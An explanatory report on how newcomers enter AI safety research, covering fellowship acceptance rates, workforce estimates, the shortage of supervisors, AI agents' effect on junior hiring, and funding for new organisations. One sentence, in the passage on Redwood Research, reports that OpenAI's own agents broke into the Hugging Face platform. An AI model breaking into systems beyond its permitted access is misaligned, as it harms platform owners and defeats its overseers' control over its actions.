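# AI safety hiring and the limited capacity to take on junior researchers

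## How newcomers enter AI safety research, and how many get in

AI safety is work aimed at preventing serious harm from advanced AI. Technical researchers study AI systems themselves, for instance by testing models for dangerous behaviour. Other people work on law and government policy, or help run the organisations in the field.

Students and young professionals interested in AI safety usually hear that the work is urgent because AI able to do most human intellectual work may be only a few years away. Most who apply find no place. One applicant, Garg, wrote in *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships* (December 2026) that he had spent several months trying for AI safety posts, "mostly unsuccessfully, so far". Some critics conclude that advisers should stop pushing juniors towards jobs that don't exist, while others want the field to create more jobs. Figures are patchy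 both for how many people want to enter the field and for how many it takes, so the size of the mismatch is uncertain.

### The usual route

Newcomers typically start with an introductory course, such as one run by the training organisation BlueDot Impact. They then do a first project under a mentor, often part-time and remote. The next step is a full-time fellowship, a training programme of a few months built around one research project. The last step is a job, or a grant to work independently or start an organisation.

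People often skip stages. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* (2026) sorts several dozen programmes into stages like these, though one reader objected that it had grouped part-time programmes with a far more competitive full-time one. In *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, Clay examined 647 alumni profiles from nine of the later-stage fellowships and found that only 12.4% of the fellows had done another fellowship beforehand. The true share is probably higher, since people tend to leave less prestigious programmes off their LinkedIn pages, but fellows still don't all seem to go through every stage in order.

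A full-time fellowship resembles a short research job. MATS, one of the largest, offers ten weeks in Berkeley or London with a stipend of $5,000 a month, another $8,000 a month for computing, and free housing and meals. Pivotal, a nine-week fellowship in London, gives each fellow a weekly meeting with a mentor and funds up to six more months for strong projects. AI companies now run their own fellowships. Anthropic has taken more than 200 fellows since early 2025, for four months each. Over 35% of the fellows from past cohorts later joined the company full-time, so the fellowship is also a way for Anthropic to recruit staff. OpenAI (2026) announced a pilot fellowship running from September 2026 to February 2027.

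Companies, nonprofits, university groups and governments hire people afterwards. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* lists organisations of each kind with rough staff numbers. It estimates that Anthropic has 40 technical safety staff, Google DeepMind 30 and OpenAI 15. METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do, has 31, and most other nonprofits are smaller. University groups mostly have between three and twenty people. Governments have become large employers by the field's standards. The UK's AI Security Institute has about 75 people across technical and policy work, and the European AI Office has about 50. More than half the organisations on the list were founded in 2022 or later.

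### One selection round, stage by stage

The best public data on who gets in come from MATS, which published the numbers for its summer 2026 cohort in *B1 — How many applicants made it to each stage?*.

| Stage | People | Share of all applicants | Share of previous stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 | 100% | – |
| Passed the first screen | 1,991 | 90.4% | 90.4% |
| Reached mentors | 804 | 36.5% | 40.4% |
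| Got a work test or interview | 519 | 23.6% | 64.6% |
| Ranked by at least one mentor | 189 | 8.6% | 36.4% |
| Received an offer | 126 | 5.7% | 66.7% |

The first screen did little. A language model read the applications and removed people who clearly fell below a minimum standard, which left nine in ten. At the second stage a language model graded the survivors' materials against set criteria. On the empirical track, for people who run experiments on AI models (1,683 of the applicants had ticked it), MATS combined the grades like this:

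score = 0.50 × research skills + 0.35 × technical execution + 0.15 × soft skills

Technical execution was weighted 50% machine-learning engineering, 30% software engineering and 20% mathematics. MATS also multiplied the research grade by 1.0 if the applicant's experience directly matched the projects on offer, 0.85 if it was adjacent and 0.60 if it was distant. A researcher from a distant field could therefore get at most 0.30 from research skills, compared with 0.50 for a direct match.

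That score removed 1,187 people, more than any other step, before any mentor had looked at them. MATS explains the cut as a way to shrink the pool to a size that mentors could review. Many people were therefore rejected because reading time was limited, so the 5.7% doesn't measure how many of the 2,203 would have done good research.

The 63 people whom mentors ranked but who were only waitlisted are better evidence of a shortage of places, because a mentor had assessed each of them and thought them worth ranking. Taken at face value, the cohort could have grown by half before mentors ran out of people they had ranked. That is a real shortage, but far smaller than seventeen good applicants per place would imply. The true shortage could be larger, because a mentor with two openings has little reason to rank a tenth candidate.

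Offer rates also varied by track. About 6.4% of applicants who selected the empirical track got an offer, compared with 3.8% for policy and strategy and 2.2% for compute infrastructure. Applicants could select several tracks, so these groups overlap.

MATS used to be much easier to enter. It accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022, its first round with open applications, and 4.3% in summer 2025. The 2026 rate was 5.7%, but this doesn't show that entry got easier, because MATS reorganised its selection stages that year and the rate depends heavily on who counts as an applicant. The 4.3% is a share of everyone who filled in the first form. Among people who completed every stage in 2025, the rate was about 7%. Many people drop out between stages, partly because of the workload. yeedrag (2025), in *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results*, logged 22 hours on one unsuccessful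 MATS application: four on the general form, thirteen on questions from individual mentors, two on a coding test and three on a work test. A shorter first form attracts more casual applicants, which lowers the headline rate even if serious candidates face the same odds as before. The exact size of the drop since 2022 is therefore uncertain, but even 7% is far below 33%.

Pivotal typically accepts around 3% of applicants and estimates that similar programmes accept 1–5%. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (Żurek, 2026) finds acceptance rates below 3% at many fellowships, some of which still leave places unfilled.

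### Graduates and jobs

Even with acceptance rates this low, Żurek expects 2,000 to 2,500 fellows to graduate from research programmes in 2026. The usual figure for the whole field is about 1,100 people. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* is the source of that figure, and it estimates 600 full-time equivalents in technical work and 500 in everything else as of September 2025. On those numbers, a single year's graduates would be about twice the existing workforce.

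The headcount is unreliable, though. Its compiler found organisations with an AI search tool, then visited their websites and estimated how many staff they had. This method misses people who do safety research under another label, and an academic in the field complained in the comments that there are many of them. Other errors inflate the count. A member of one Cambridge centre thought that perhaps a quarter of the 25 people listed there belonged in it, and the nonprofit Apart Research appears twice in the technical list, once with 10 staff and once with 40. On balance, the total is probably too low by now. If 35% of Anthropic's 200 or so fellows joined the company, that would be about 70 hires (somewhat fewer, since not all of them have finished), but the list gives Anthropic only 40 technical safety staff. Żurek looked for a reliable 2026 figure and found none.

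Comparing the number of graduates with the number of job openings is somewhat more useful than comparing it with the existing workforce, since most existing jobs are filled. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* fits a growth rate of 21% a year to technical staff. On a base of 620, that means about 130 additional jobs in the following year, plus any vacancies from people leaving. The gap between graduates and openings therefore looks very large.

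Fewer people are looking for a first job than the 2,000 graduations suggest, partly because some people complete more than one fellowship. In Clay's data, 21.5% of fellows had done at least one other fellowship, and 11.1% had done one afterwards. If all those repeats fell within the same year, the 2,000 to 2,500 graduations would represent about 1,650 to 2,050 people. Most repeats probably span more than one year, which makes this correction too large, but the unlisted programmes on people's profiles would make it too small. Some programmes are also part-time. SPAR, which is remote and pays no stipend, took about 300 people in one 2025 round, and many people in a programme like that already have a degree to finish or a job to keep. Others go on to doctorates, as some of Pivotal's alumni did. Żurek doesn't break down her total by hours or career stage, so the number to subtract is unknown,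 but it would have to be very large to leave only a few hundred job-seekers.

The trend points towards more crowding. Ryan Kidd, who helps to lead MATS, has put the growth in applications from would-be fellows at 1.8 times a year, and the growth in deployed researchers (people actually working in the field) at 1.25 times a year. The number of applications per working researcher then grows by

1.8 ÷ 1.25 = 1.44 times a year,

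and it doubles in ln 2 ÷ ln 1.44 ≈ 1.9 years. Four years at that pace would multiply it by more than four.

Application counts overstate the number of people applying, because some people apply more than once. MATS's *B8 — Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* reports that 569 of the summer 2026 applicants, about 26%, had applied to MATS before, and people like yeedrag apply to several fellowships in one season. Repeat applications distort the growth rate only if each person sends more of them than a year earlier. That seems likely, because rejected people reapply and MATS's move to three cohorts a year gives them more chances to do so. Suppose the number of applications per person rises by 20% a year (an invented figure, for illustration). The number of people applying would then grow by a factor of 1.5 a year, and the number of applicants per working researcher would grow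 by a factor of 1.2, doubling in nearly four years instead of two. Kidd's figures also compare demand for one well-known fellowship with the workforce of a whole field. The number of applicants per researcher still seems to be rising, but doubling every two years is closer to an upper bound on the speed.

### What becomes of the fellows

MATS says that 80% of its alumni who graduated before 2025 work on AI safety or security, and that 10% co-founded an organisation in the area. These figures suggest that the surplus of junior researchers isn't very serious, at least for people who get into MATS.

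Clay estimated that roughly 80% of alumni across the nine fellowships in his data were working in AI safety, which would suggest that MATS does not stand out. He made the estimate quickly, using AI tools and his own judgement of who counted as working in the field, and he calls it directional. His data also leave out anyone who didn't mention the fellowship on LinkedIn, and people who left the field have less reason to mention it. Żurek doubts that the share across all fellowships is much above 80% and sees several reasons why it could be lower, particularly for short or remote programmes. Most other fellowships lack the prestige that helps MATS alumni with employers.

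The other published outcomes are hard to compare. Thomas-Walters (2026), in *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, audited 17 programmes and found claims ranging from 90% of alumni in the field, at the London programme LASR Labs, to 25% of graduates in "impactful roles" within six months, at BlueDot, which doesn't define the term. Only two of the 17 publish a response rate for the survey behind their claims, and none compares its fellows with rejected applicants. MATS acknowledges that successful alumni were more likely to answer its late 2025 survey of 123 alumni, and advises treating the results as an upper bound.

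Without a comparison group, a high placement rate may mostly reflect whom the programme picked. Thomas-Walters points out that 30% of MATS alumni said they would have taken part without any stipend, and people that determined might well have found their own way in. A placement also adds to the field only if nobody equally good would have filled the job. That condition is hard to meet for junior research posts because they have so many applicants. A fellowship can therefore have an excellent placement record while mostly affecting who gets the existing jobs. Kidd replied that MATS exists chiefly to get talented people into the field sooner, which is a fair defence of the programme but doesn't address whether there are enough jobs. An inexpensive way to get a comparison group would be to follow the people who just missed a place, such as the 63 on the 2026 waitlist, and see where they are after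 eighteen months.

The growing number of fellows is the bigger reason to doubt that the 80% figure will last. MATS trained 446 fellows in its first four years, a little over 110 a year, and will now train about 360 a year in three cohorts of about 120. The alumni behind the 80% figure were looking for work before that expansion, when there were also fewer graduates of other programmes. If all the fellowships together were to place 80% of their 2026 graduates in AI safety, they would need 1,600 to 2,000 jobs, more than the entire field had in the 2025 count. Even after a generous correction for repeat fellows, they would need about 1,300 to 1,600. Hiring that many people in one year would mean that the count had missed a large part of the field, or that employers had started to grow several times faster than they did up to 2025.

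## Why organisations take on few juniors: the limits of supervision

Many AI safety employers say they would like to hire far more people but lack senior researchers with the time to supervise newcomers. Most of the evidence comes from two rounds of interviews that MATS held with employers, in early 2024 and late 2025. MATS trains the people those employers hire, so it has a stake in the findings.

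### What employers wanted in 2024

*Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams* (2024) summarises 31 anonymous interviews that yams, Jones and colleagues at MATS held with senior researchers, heads of organisations, funders and policy experts. It does not report how many interviewees held each view.

They sorted researchers into three types. Connectors originate research programmes by linking theory to experiment. Iterators run experiments quickly within an existing programme. Amplifiers know enough about research to do some themselves, but their main strength is managing people and projects. Employers of different kinds wanted different types:

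| Employer | Wanted most | Wanted next |
|---|---|---|
| Safety teams at large AI companies | Iterators | Amplifiers |
| Small technical organisations (under 10 staff) | Iterators | Machine-learning engineers |
| Growing technical organisations (10–30 staff) | Amplifiers | Iterators |
| Independent research | Iterators | Connectors |

The large companies had a backlog of experiments and wanted experienced people to work through it. Most small organisations had formed around one Connector's ideas and had little use for a second Connector. Organisations began to need someone to manage staff when they reached about 20 people. Demand for Connectors was low nearly everywhere, yet many MATS applicants hoped to become one. This put juniors with their own research ideas at a disadvantage, because an inexperienced Connector usually contributes little, whereas even an inexperienced Iterator can help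 a team that has many experiments to run.

The study began as a check on the common claim that the field's main shortage is of research leaders. The interviews supported this mainly for mid-sized organisations that wanted more leadership time, and even there people skills often mattered more than research vision. Smaller organisations already had a founder, senior advisers and plenty of ideas.

Organisations wanted more Iterators, but much of that demand depended on finding managers first. In the comments under the study, yams wrote that many interviewees had said something like "50 more iterators, 10 amplifiers to manage them, and 1-2 connectors", and estimated that one manager makes room for five to ten more Iterators. When a reader objected that the hundredth person working on one research topic would add little, yams replied that each programme could probably take over 100 Iterators if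 it had enough managers and, to a lesser extent, enough money. A commenter from Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies the inner workings of models, said that managers were the most important people it was trying to hire.

### How a shortage of supervisors closes junior posts

In interviews for MATS in late 2025, John Teichman spoke to 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. He describes the result as a synthesis of impressions rather than a quantitative study, but it explains step by step how a field with money and unmet needs can still turn juniors away.

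Few people in the field are senior enough to supervise others, and each can take on only so many juniors before the quality of the work falls, even when there is money to hire more. Organisations therefore look for people who need very little supervision, typically experienced researchers who can set their own direction and contribute at once. A bad hire would use up supervision that the organisation can't spare, so employers also want strong evidence before they commit. They most trust their own experience of working with the candidate, or a recommendation from a colleague whose judgement they know. Ordinary academic references count for little, because professors tend to call all their students brilliant. Few employers will therefore risk hiring a junior whom nobody in the field has worked with, however talented.

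Ryan Kidd of MATS described the same test in *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, a Cognitive Revolution podcast interview. Employers ask whether a candidate is good enough to justify the extra management and could soon take on some management too. Kidd also mentioned managers at OpenAI with 10 to 20 people under them, and one on Anthropic's alignment science team with 18. These teams exceed the limit of five to ten, but a manager with 18 reports who did nothing else in a 40-hour week would have little more than two hours for each. Only people who need little guidance can work that way, so large teams have a high bar for entry.

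Employers also have trouble telling who needs little guidance. Teichman's interviewees said that a three-month fellowship is often too short to separate independent researchers from people who do well only under close supervision. Some wanted longer trials, while others suggested four-week trials purely for hiring, which would let them assess four or five times as many people but produce less research. Interviewees also liked the idea of a standard written evaluation from each fellow's mentor. Better information might persuade an employer to fill a post that it would otherwise leave empty. But it wouldn't give senior researchers more time to supervise, so it would probably affect who gets hired more than how many people are hired.

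Supervision isn't the limit everywhere. Some larger organisations had room for more people, but internal headcount rules stopped them from hiring. Training more supervisors would not help juniors there. The AI companies also fill many of the jobs building safety measures into products with their existing engineers, who already know the company's systems. People finishing fellowships have a better chance at the research jobs.

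### A model of supervision and hiring

A small model makes the effect of supervision easier to see. All its numbers are invented. Suppose a field has 100 seniors, each supervising five juniors, so there are 500 junior posts and all are full. Over a year 5% of the juniors (25 people) become seniors and 5% of the seniors (5 people) leave. The field then has

100 + 25 − 5 = 120 seniors,

who can supervise 600 juniors. Of the original juniors, 475 remain. That leaves 125 places for newcomers: 100 new posts and 25 that the promoted juniors vacated.

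If *k* is the number of juniors per senior, the general rule is

places open = (*k* + 1) × promotions − *k* × seniors leaving.

With five juniors per senior, every promotion opens six places, five under the new senior and one in the post left behind. Every senior who leaves closes five. Changing one assumption at a time gives these results after a year:

| Assumption | Seniors | Junior posts | Places open |
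|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of juniors promoted | 120 | 600 | 125 |
| 10% of juniors promoted | 145 | 725 | 275 |
| 5% promoted, six juniors per senior | 120 | 720 | 245 |
| 5% promoted, four juniors per senior | 120 | 480 | 5 |

In this model, turning juniors into supervisors helps newcomers far more than attracting more applicants does. Doubling the promotion rate more than doubles the openings, and recruiting one experienced person from outside who can supervise at once opens five places. A bigger pool of applicants might contain better candidates, but it doesn't add places. If 1,000 people apply for the 125 places, 12.5% get one, and if 2,000 apply, 6.25% do.

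The first version of the model grows by 20% a year, close to the 21% that *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* fitted to technical staff. This match isn't evidence for the invented rates, since many other combinations would give the same growth. But the model shows how unusual the fastest-growing teams are. Kidd told Cognitive Revolution that Anthropic's alignment science team was tripling every year. To triple by promotion alone with five juniors per senior, a team would have to promote 41% of its juniors to supervisor each year. A team growing that fast almost certainly hires seniors from elsewhere or gives each senior more people to manage. If the seniors come from other safety organisations, the loss of junior places there offsets some of the team's new ones.

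The model optimistically assumes that each new senior comes with funding for five more salaries, and that promoting people faster doesn't make them worse supervisors. If a junior is promoted too early and supervises badly, the six places that open may produce few future seniors.

Organisations could also let each senior researcher take on more juniors by giving part of the supervision to someone else, such as a research manager. The manager can keep projects on schedule and help people with their plans, leaving the senior researcher to give only scientific advice. MATS pairs its mentors with research managers in this way, and Google DeepMind separates people managers from research leads. In *The most overlooked roles in AI safety*, which draws on Kidd's views, the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours calls research management a substantial bottleneck. It thinks these jobs are hard to fill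 partly because people who care about AI safety usually want to do the research themselves. It adds that former project managers and executive coaches can be excellent at the work without being great researchers.

Kidd seems stricter in his interview with Cognitive Revolution, where he said that hiring good people managers who also have the necessary research experience is like trying to hit two bullseyes. The two views are compatible if research managers need to understand the work but don't need to be outstanding at it. Employers who insist on outstanding ability in both management and research would then be making their own shortage worse. The shortage doesn't extend to applicants for support jobs in general. Kidd told Haimes, host of the podcast *Into AI Safety*, that MATS had recently hired only 2–3% of applicants for its operations jobs.

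### AI agents and junior research work

AI might ease the shortage of supervisors or remove the need for many juniors. Teichman's interviewees expected demand for juniors who mainly do technical tasks to fall within two to five years. They also said that senior engineers get far more out of AI coding tools than juniors do, because seniors notice and fix badly designed code that juniors often accept and build on until somebody has to rewrite the whole thing. Employers still wanted Iterators in late 2025, but Teichman added in a comment that AI companies expect AI to replace most of an Iterator's skills within a few years and increasingly look for exceptional judgement about which experiments are worth running.

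At Anthropic, at least, juniors have fallen from 27% to 9% of new technical hires since early 2025, and from 21% to 14% of all technical staff, according to *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*, from the Chinese business site 华尔街见闻. In an internal survey in April 2026, about a third of machine-learning managers and a fifth of software engineering managers said they had hired fewer people because of AI. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August 2026 the AI agents that staff directed interactively were working six hours for every hour worked by an employee. In the research organisation the ratio was 19 to 1, according to a Korean summary of the study, *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026).

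The change was smaller in absolute terms than those percentages suggest, because the company tripled in size in a year. If its technical staff tripled too, 21 juniors in every 100 staff became 42 in 300, so the number of juniors doubled. The number of juniors hired fell only if total technical hiring grew less than threefold. Anthropic may therefore have taken on about as many juniors as before, while far more people wanted to get in.

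It is also hard to say how much of the shift AI caused. Anthropic became richer and better known over the same period, so it could probably attract more experienced people anyway. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Report on AI and Hiring Draws Doubt* (2026), researchers quoted in the *Guardian* questioned the report's motives and framing. Anthropic was preparing to list its shares, and it sells the agents in question. The managers' survey is better evidence than the hiring shares because it included direct questions about AI, but most managers didn't report cutting back. The figures also cover all of Anthropic's technical departments, and the safety teams may have hired differently.

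Data from other employers show a similar pattern. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) used monthly records from the largest US payroll company and found a 16% relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, after controlling for shocks to individual firms. Employment of experienced workers held steady. The losses were mainly in occupations where AI does the work itself rather than helping a person do it. *AI-native startups hire fewer juniors, Harvard finds* (Stan, 2026) reports a study by Harvard and INSEAD researchers in which start-ups built around AI did 15% less entry-level hiring than comparable firms. Neither study looked at AI safety, where an employer might take on a junior it doesn't strictly need so that it has another supervisor in three years.

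Some people in the software industry think juniors have become a better investment. Willison (2026) reports that participants at a retreat held by the software consultancy Thoughtworks thought AI tools get juniors past the early period when they cost more than they contribute. They also thought juniors use the tools better than seniors do, because they have no old habits to unlearn. Kidd has made a similar point about young researchers. Teichman's interviewees were talking about the ability to spot bad output, so these views don't quite contradict theirs. A junior can be quick with an agent and still miss a flaw in an experiment. Spotting flaws seems more important than speed in research whose conclusions other people will rely on, and that favours seniors.

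Checking agents' work may also take up time that senior researchers would otherwise spend with juniors. Wilmers and colleagues found that human attention had become the limit on what agents could produce. Even non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their agents wrote. In the invented model, if each senior supervised four juniors instead of five, the year's openings would fall from 125 to 5. They would recover to 96 the following year if the ratio fell no further.

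The tools might also free up some of that time. In an earlier study of its own staff, Anthropic found that they were asking Claude many of the questions they used to ask colleagues. Fewer interruptions could let a senior supervise more people. But some staff also reported fewer chances for mentorship, and one said that juniors came with questions less often. If juniors pick up less judgement from their seniors as a result, fewer of them will become supervisors, which would be a serious loss, judging by the model. Nobody has yet measured which effect is larger in AI safety.

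### Are supervisors really that scarce?

The MATS interviews probably understate how many people the field could use if it had more organisations, because they covered only existing employers and mostly asked what those employers needed. One reader of the 2024 study compared this to asking a company how many chief executives it wants. Existing organisations had little use for more Connectors because each already had its founder, but every new organisation would need a Connector and would then hire its own Iterators.

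MATS raises money to train juniors, so it gains little from reporting that employers can't absorb them, which makes that finding more believable. But it does gain from the finding that employers rely on fellowships and on references from known mentors, since it supplies both. Employers have a reason to blame a lack of good candidates or senior time, because that sounds better than admitting they don't want to spend money on training. Interviews alone therefore can't show how much of the shortage is their choice.

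The number of people who offer to mentor is a more direct test. In *AI safety undervalues founders*, Kidd reported that applications to mentor at MATS were growing 2.2 times a year, faster than applications from would-be fellows. MATS accepted everyone who applied to mentor in summer 2022, and 27% for winter 2026. If applications grew at the same pace throughout those three and a half years, the number of accepted mentors grew by a factor of

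2.2^3.5 × 0.27 ≈ 4.3,

or about 1.5 times a year, compared with Kidd's 1.25 for researchers working in the field.

More people want to mentor than MATS judges good enough to accept, but even good mentors may not be very scarce. Kidd told Haimes that 275 people applied to mentor in summer 2026 and that MATS rejected about 80% of them, which leaves roughly 55. After thirty advisers reviewed the applications, MATS accepted the top tenth outright, rejected the bottom 40%, and chose among the rest partly on past ratings and partly to cover a wide range of research. Kidd also said that at least 100, perhaps 150, of the mentors MATS turned away were above its quality bar, and that he passes such people on to other programmes. He may have been counting several rounds together. If he meant a single round, MATS turned away two or three times as many good mentors as it took.

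In the same interview, Kidd called mentorship the main bottleneck in AI safety. This is hard to reconcile with so many unused mentors, unless he meant the supervision of permanent staff. Mentoring a fellow is a much smaller commitment than employing one, because an employer has to fund a salary for years and deal with the consequences of a poor hire. The surplus of mentors is therefore good evidence that fellowships could train more people, but weaker evidence that employers could hire them.

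Still, some of those 100 or more researchers could presumably supervise a permanent junior if somebody paid for the post. Marius Hobbhahn, who founded the safety organisation Apollo Research, argues that people become good mentors by getting the chance to mentor. If he is right, the supply of supervisors depends partly on how many posts the field creates.

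## Whether new organisations and more money can create places

*There should be more AI safety orgs* (Hobbhahn, September 2023) argued that the field was wasting good people because its organisations grew too slowly to hire them, and that the remedy was to start more organisations. Hobbhahn called the piece biased because he had recently founded one himself.

### Hobbhahn's argument

His evidence was mostly that capable applicants were being rejected. Apollo was hiring at the time, and he thought its applicants alone could staff a handful of new organisations. Training programmes were also turning away strong people. He didn't think independent research on small grants could make up for the shortage of jobs, because people with families or established careers rarely accept the risk and most people prefer to work in a team.

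At least one reader fitted this description. Nathan Helm-Burger, a machine-learning engineer who had led a team, commented that many safety organisations had rejected him over a year and a half. He later added that the post had led him to a good position, so part of his trouble had apparently been finding the right employer, which more organisations wouldn't necessarily fix. Another reader asked why salaries were so high if good applicants were so plentiful. Employers were probably competing for the few people who needed no supervision. Hobbhahn himself complained that safety organisations could hire only people who contributed from day one, whereas most industries treat a new hire's first months as an investment.

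He guessed that there were between 2 and 20 times as many suitable people as places. The low figure includes only people who could contribute meaningfully within a month of being hired, while the high figure adds those who would need up to half a year and decent mentorship. He said he had no solid method, only impressions from his own hiring, other organisations' rejections and conversations with employers. The high figure is a poor guide to how much work the field was losing, because the field may not have had enough mentors for the additional people. The low figure is more believable, and is close to the ratio in MATS's summer 2026 round, where mentors ranked 1.5 candidates for every offer, though a fellowship place isn't a job.

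Hobbhahn wanted at least half of MATS fellows to be hired straight after the programme, and said the field wasn't close. MATS later reported that 80% of its alumni were working in AI safety or security, but that figure doesn't show how many were hired straight after the programme.

He also thought the field had to grow very fast. If making AI safe were as large a task as the Manhattan Project (130,000 people) or the Apollo programme (400,000), a field of 100 to 500 people would have to grow about a thousandfold. He preferred to plan for advanced AI by 2033 or earlier, which in his view called for tenfold growth every two years. Existing organisations might manage tenfold every four. The field has grown much more slowly than either. At the 21% a year that *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* fitted to technical staff, tenfold growth takes

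ln 10 ÷ ln 1.21 ≈ 12 years.

The comparison with the Manhattan Project is loose because most of the project's workers built or ran industrial plants, and Hobbhahn called this part of his argument fairly speculative. But anyone who expects advanced AI within a few years and thinks the field is several times too small would reach the same conclusion about the speed of its growth.

Finally, he argued that little would be lost even if more than half of the new organisations failed, because most of their staff would otherwise have done no safety work, and some might have joined teams that make AI more capable. After a failure, staff could take their new skills to another safety organisation. He proposed starter grants of $100,000 to $300,000 per person for groups of up to five, covering salaries, computing and an office for about a year. A group of five would cost $0.5 million to $1.5 million.

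One of Hobbhahn's examples was Redwood Research, a safety nonprofit that had expanded quickly and then shrunk. He defended it as mostly a success because it had trained good researchers, and later events support his view. In 2026 OpenAI brought Redwood in to help investigate how OpenAI's own agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. By then Redwood was funded by a $36 million grant, according to *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026).

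The argument that little is lost when a new organisation fails is strongest for juniors who have no other way into the field, and weaker for founders. In the earlier model of supervision, a founder who leaves a team of five closes five posts, so the new organisation has to open more than five before juniors gain anything. Hobbhahn partly allowed for this by advising nearly everyone already in a safety organisation to stay there. He didn't count the time funders spend assessing a new organisation, which was very scarce in 2023.

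### Objections to starting more organisations

Some people thought new organisations would have nothing useful to do, because the field lacked good research programmes and people able to lead them. Hobbhahn replied that people learn to lead research by trying. A new group could spend its first year replicating or extending other people's work, or taking on projects that existing organisations wanted to outsource. He knew people without leadership experience whom he would trust to run a programme for three to ten researchers.

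Two commenters under Kidd's *AI safety undervalues founders* were more pessimistic. One said that founders must constantly make hard judgements without a mentor, and struggled to think of a successful safety organisation that lacked a highly experienced co-founder. Another reader asked whether Apollo had had one. The second commenter saw little point in starting a fifth company to test AI models, and thought new organisations should work on neglected problems. A group that copies existing research might still train future supervisors, so it could create places even if its findings added little. How well it trained them would depend on its leader, who would also be learning the job.

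Hobbhahn answered the shortage of mentors similarly. He added that many capable mentors worked at large companies whose safety teams grew too slowly to give them juniors. Slow growth is less of a problem now, at least at Anthropic, whose alignment science team has been tripling every year. Hobbhahn wasn't worried about operations staff either, because he had found plenty of good candidates for Apollo. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* suggests that good candidates are no longer plentiful for senior posts. Żurek reports that heads of operations are particularly scarce, and that an organisation without one may be unable to grow.

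New organisations might also speed up AI. Open Philanthropy, then the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety, had given OpenAI a large early grant, and OpenAI went on to become a leading developer. Hobbhahn replied that an organisation with less than about $50 million couldn't train models close to the most advanced ones, and that funders could choose leaders with a record of caring about safety. His reply doesn't address people who learn about AI through safety work and then leave to build it. A commenter on Kidd's post, who had helped with recruiting at AI safety workshops from 2018 to 2020, said their most obvious effect on any participant was that one left a job outside machine learning to work on making OpenAI's models more capable. One case can't show how often this happens, but small budgets don't prevent it.

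Others argued that a few exceptional people do most of the valuable work and find jobs anyway. Hobbhahn replied that nobody can reliably identify those people in advance, and that they achieve more with a team around them. He added that the argument would justify stopping growth at any size, whether 500 people or 10,000. His point about identifying people in advance is the most convincing, because large programmes can only screen applicants roughly. His point about size shows only that the argument implies no particular limit, and the ten-thousandth researcher could still contribute too little to justify a supervisor's time.

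Existing organisations could also add jobs. One commenter under Hobbhahn's post used to prefer this because those organisations already have managers and operations staff, but changed position after talking to several of them. Large organisations are harder to run and slower to change direction, and one project's mistakes can damage the reputation of the rest. A critic of Kidd's post argued instead that companies such as Anthropic and Google DeepMind can take on huge numbers of people. Both routes have worked to some extent. Anthropic has grown very fast, and more than half of the organisations in the 2025 count were founded in 2022 or later, though the count leaves out any that opened and closed in between.

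### Why funders held back in 2023

Hobbhahn guessed that funders would support new organisations that met their standards, though he wasn't sure how high those standards were. Ajeya Cotra, a senior programme officer at Open Philanthropy, replied in the comments that AI safety was a top priority there and that Open Philanthropy wanted to spend more on it. But she was the only person there who focused mainly on technical safety grants, and she had no team. She hadn't invited open applications because she couldn't have kept up with them.

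Cotra was also wary of new organisations, especially those with young founders, because they often bring complications that grants to academics don't. Open Philanthropy therefore set a higher bar for funding someone to start an organisation than for funding their training.

In *New roles on my team* (2023), Cotra explained how the work had ended up with one person. Three colleagues had left for other roles in 2021, and the two who covered for them later moved to other work. She took over in late 2022 and spent her first months dealing with researchers who had lost their funding when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed.

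A manager of the Long-Term Future Fund, which supports many individual researchers, commented that its main constraints were instead money and strategic direction, and that it was looking for a new chair. The manager expected that even if donations doubled, most new organisations would rank behind independent researchers and existing grantees. So neither funder was likely to offer Hobbhahn's starter grants on a large scale.

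### Money and grantmakers in 2026

Grants to AI safety have since grown substantially. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, gave over $400 million to the field in 2025 and plans to give over $1 billion in 2026, according to 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety*. At Hobbhahn's rates, a thousand new posts would cost $100 million to $300 million a year. That is more than all the field's funders together were spending in 2023, which he put at high double-digit millions, but 10–30% of what Coefficient Giving plans to give in 2026.

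Much larger sums may follow, but donors haven't set most of that money aside for AI safety. Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026, and its seven co-founders have said they will give away 80% of their stakes. Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, values that pledge at $112 billion at the offer price. The company also plans to put 5% of its shares into a public benefit fund, worth about $75 billion at the $1.5 trillion valuation Pollard gives. Many employees can't sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027.

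Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, has forecast that AI wealth will add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy. Stan notes that this is a modelled projection and depends on both Anthropic and OpenAI going public. The $40 billion also covers every cause, including global health and animal welfare. If 5% went to AI safety (a share chosen only for illustration), the field would receive $2 billion a year, twice what Coefficient plans for 2026. 80,000 Hours estimates that philanthropists had given AI safety less than $5 billion in total by mid-2026.

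Giving out more money also takes more grantmakers. Hazell (2026) estimated in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* that there were 30 to 60 AI safety grantmakers in the world. If they handled only Coefficient's planned $1 billion, each would direct an average of $17 million to $33 million a year, and the real average must be higher because other funders give too. At $17 million to $33 million each, directing $5 billion a year would take 150 to 300 grantmakers.

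Funders are hiring quickly. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* reports that Longview Philanthropy went from 4 grantmakers to 10 in a year and that Coefficient's technical safety team tripled. If the total number of grantmakers doubled every year, a fivefold increase would take a little over two years. That is a long wait for anyone who expects advanced AI in three years, even if it would be manageable in most fields. Żurek suspects that quality would fall if funders grew faster than Longview and Coefficient have, though no funder has said so.

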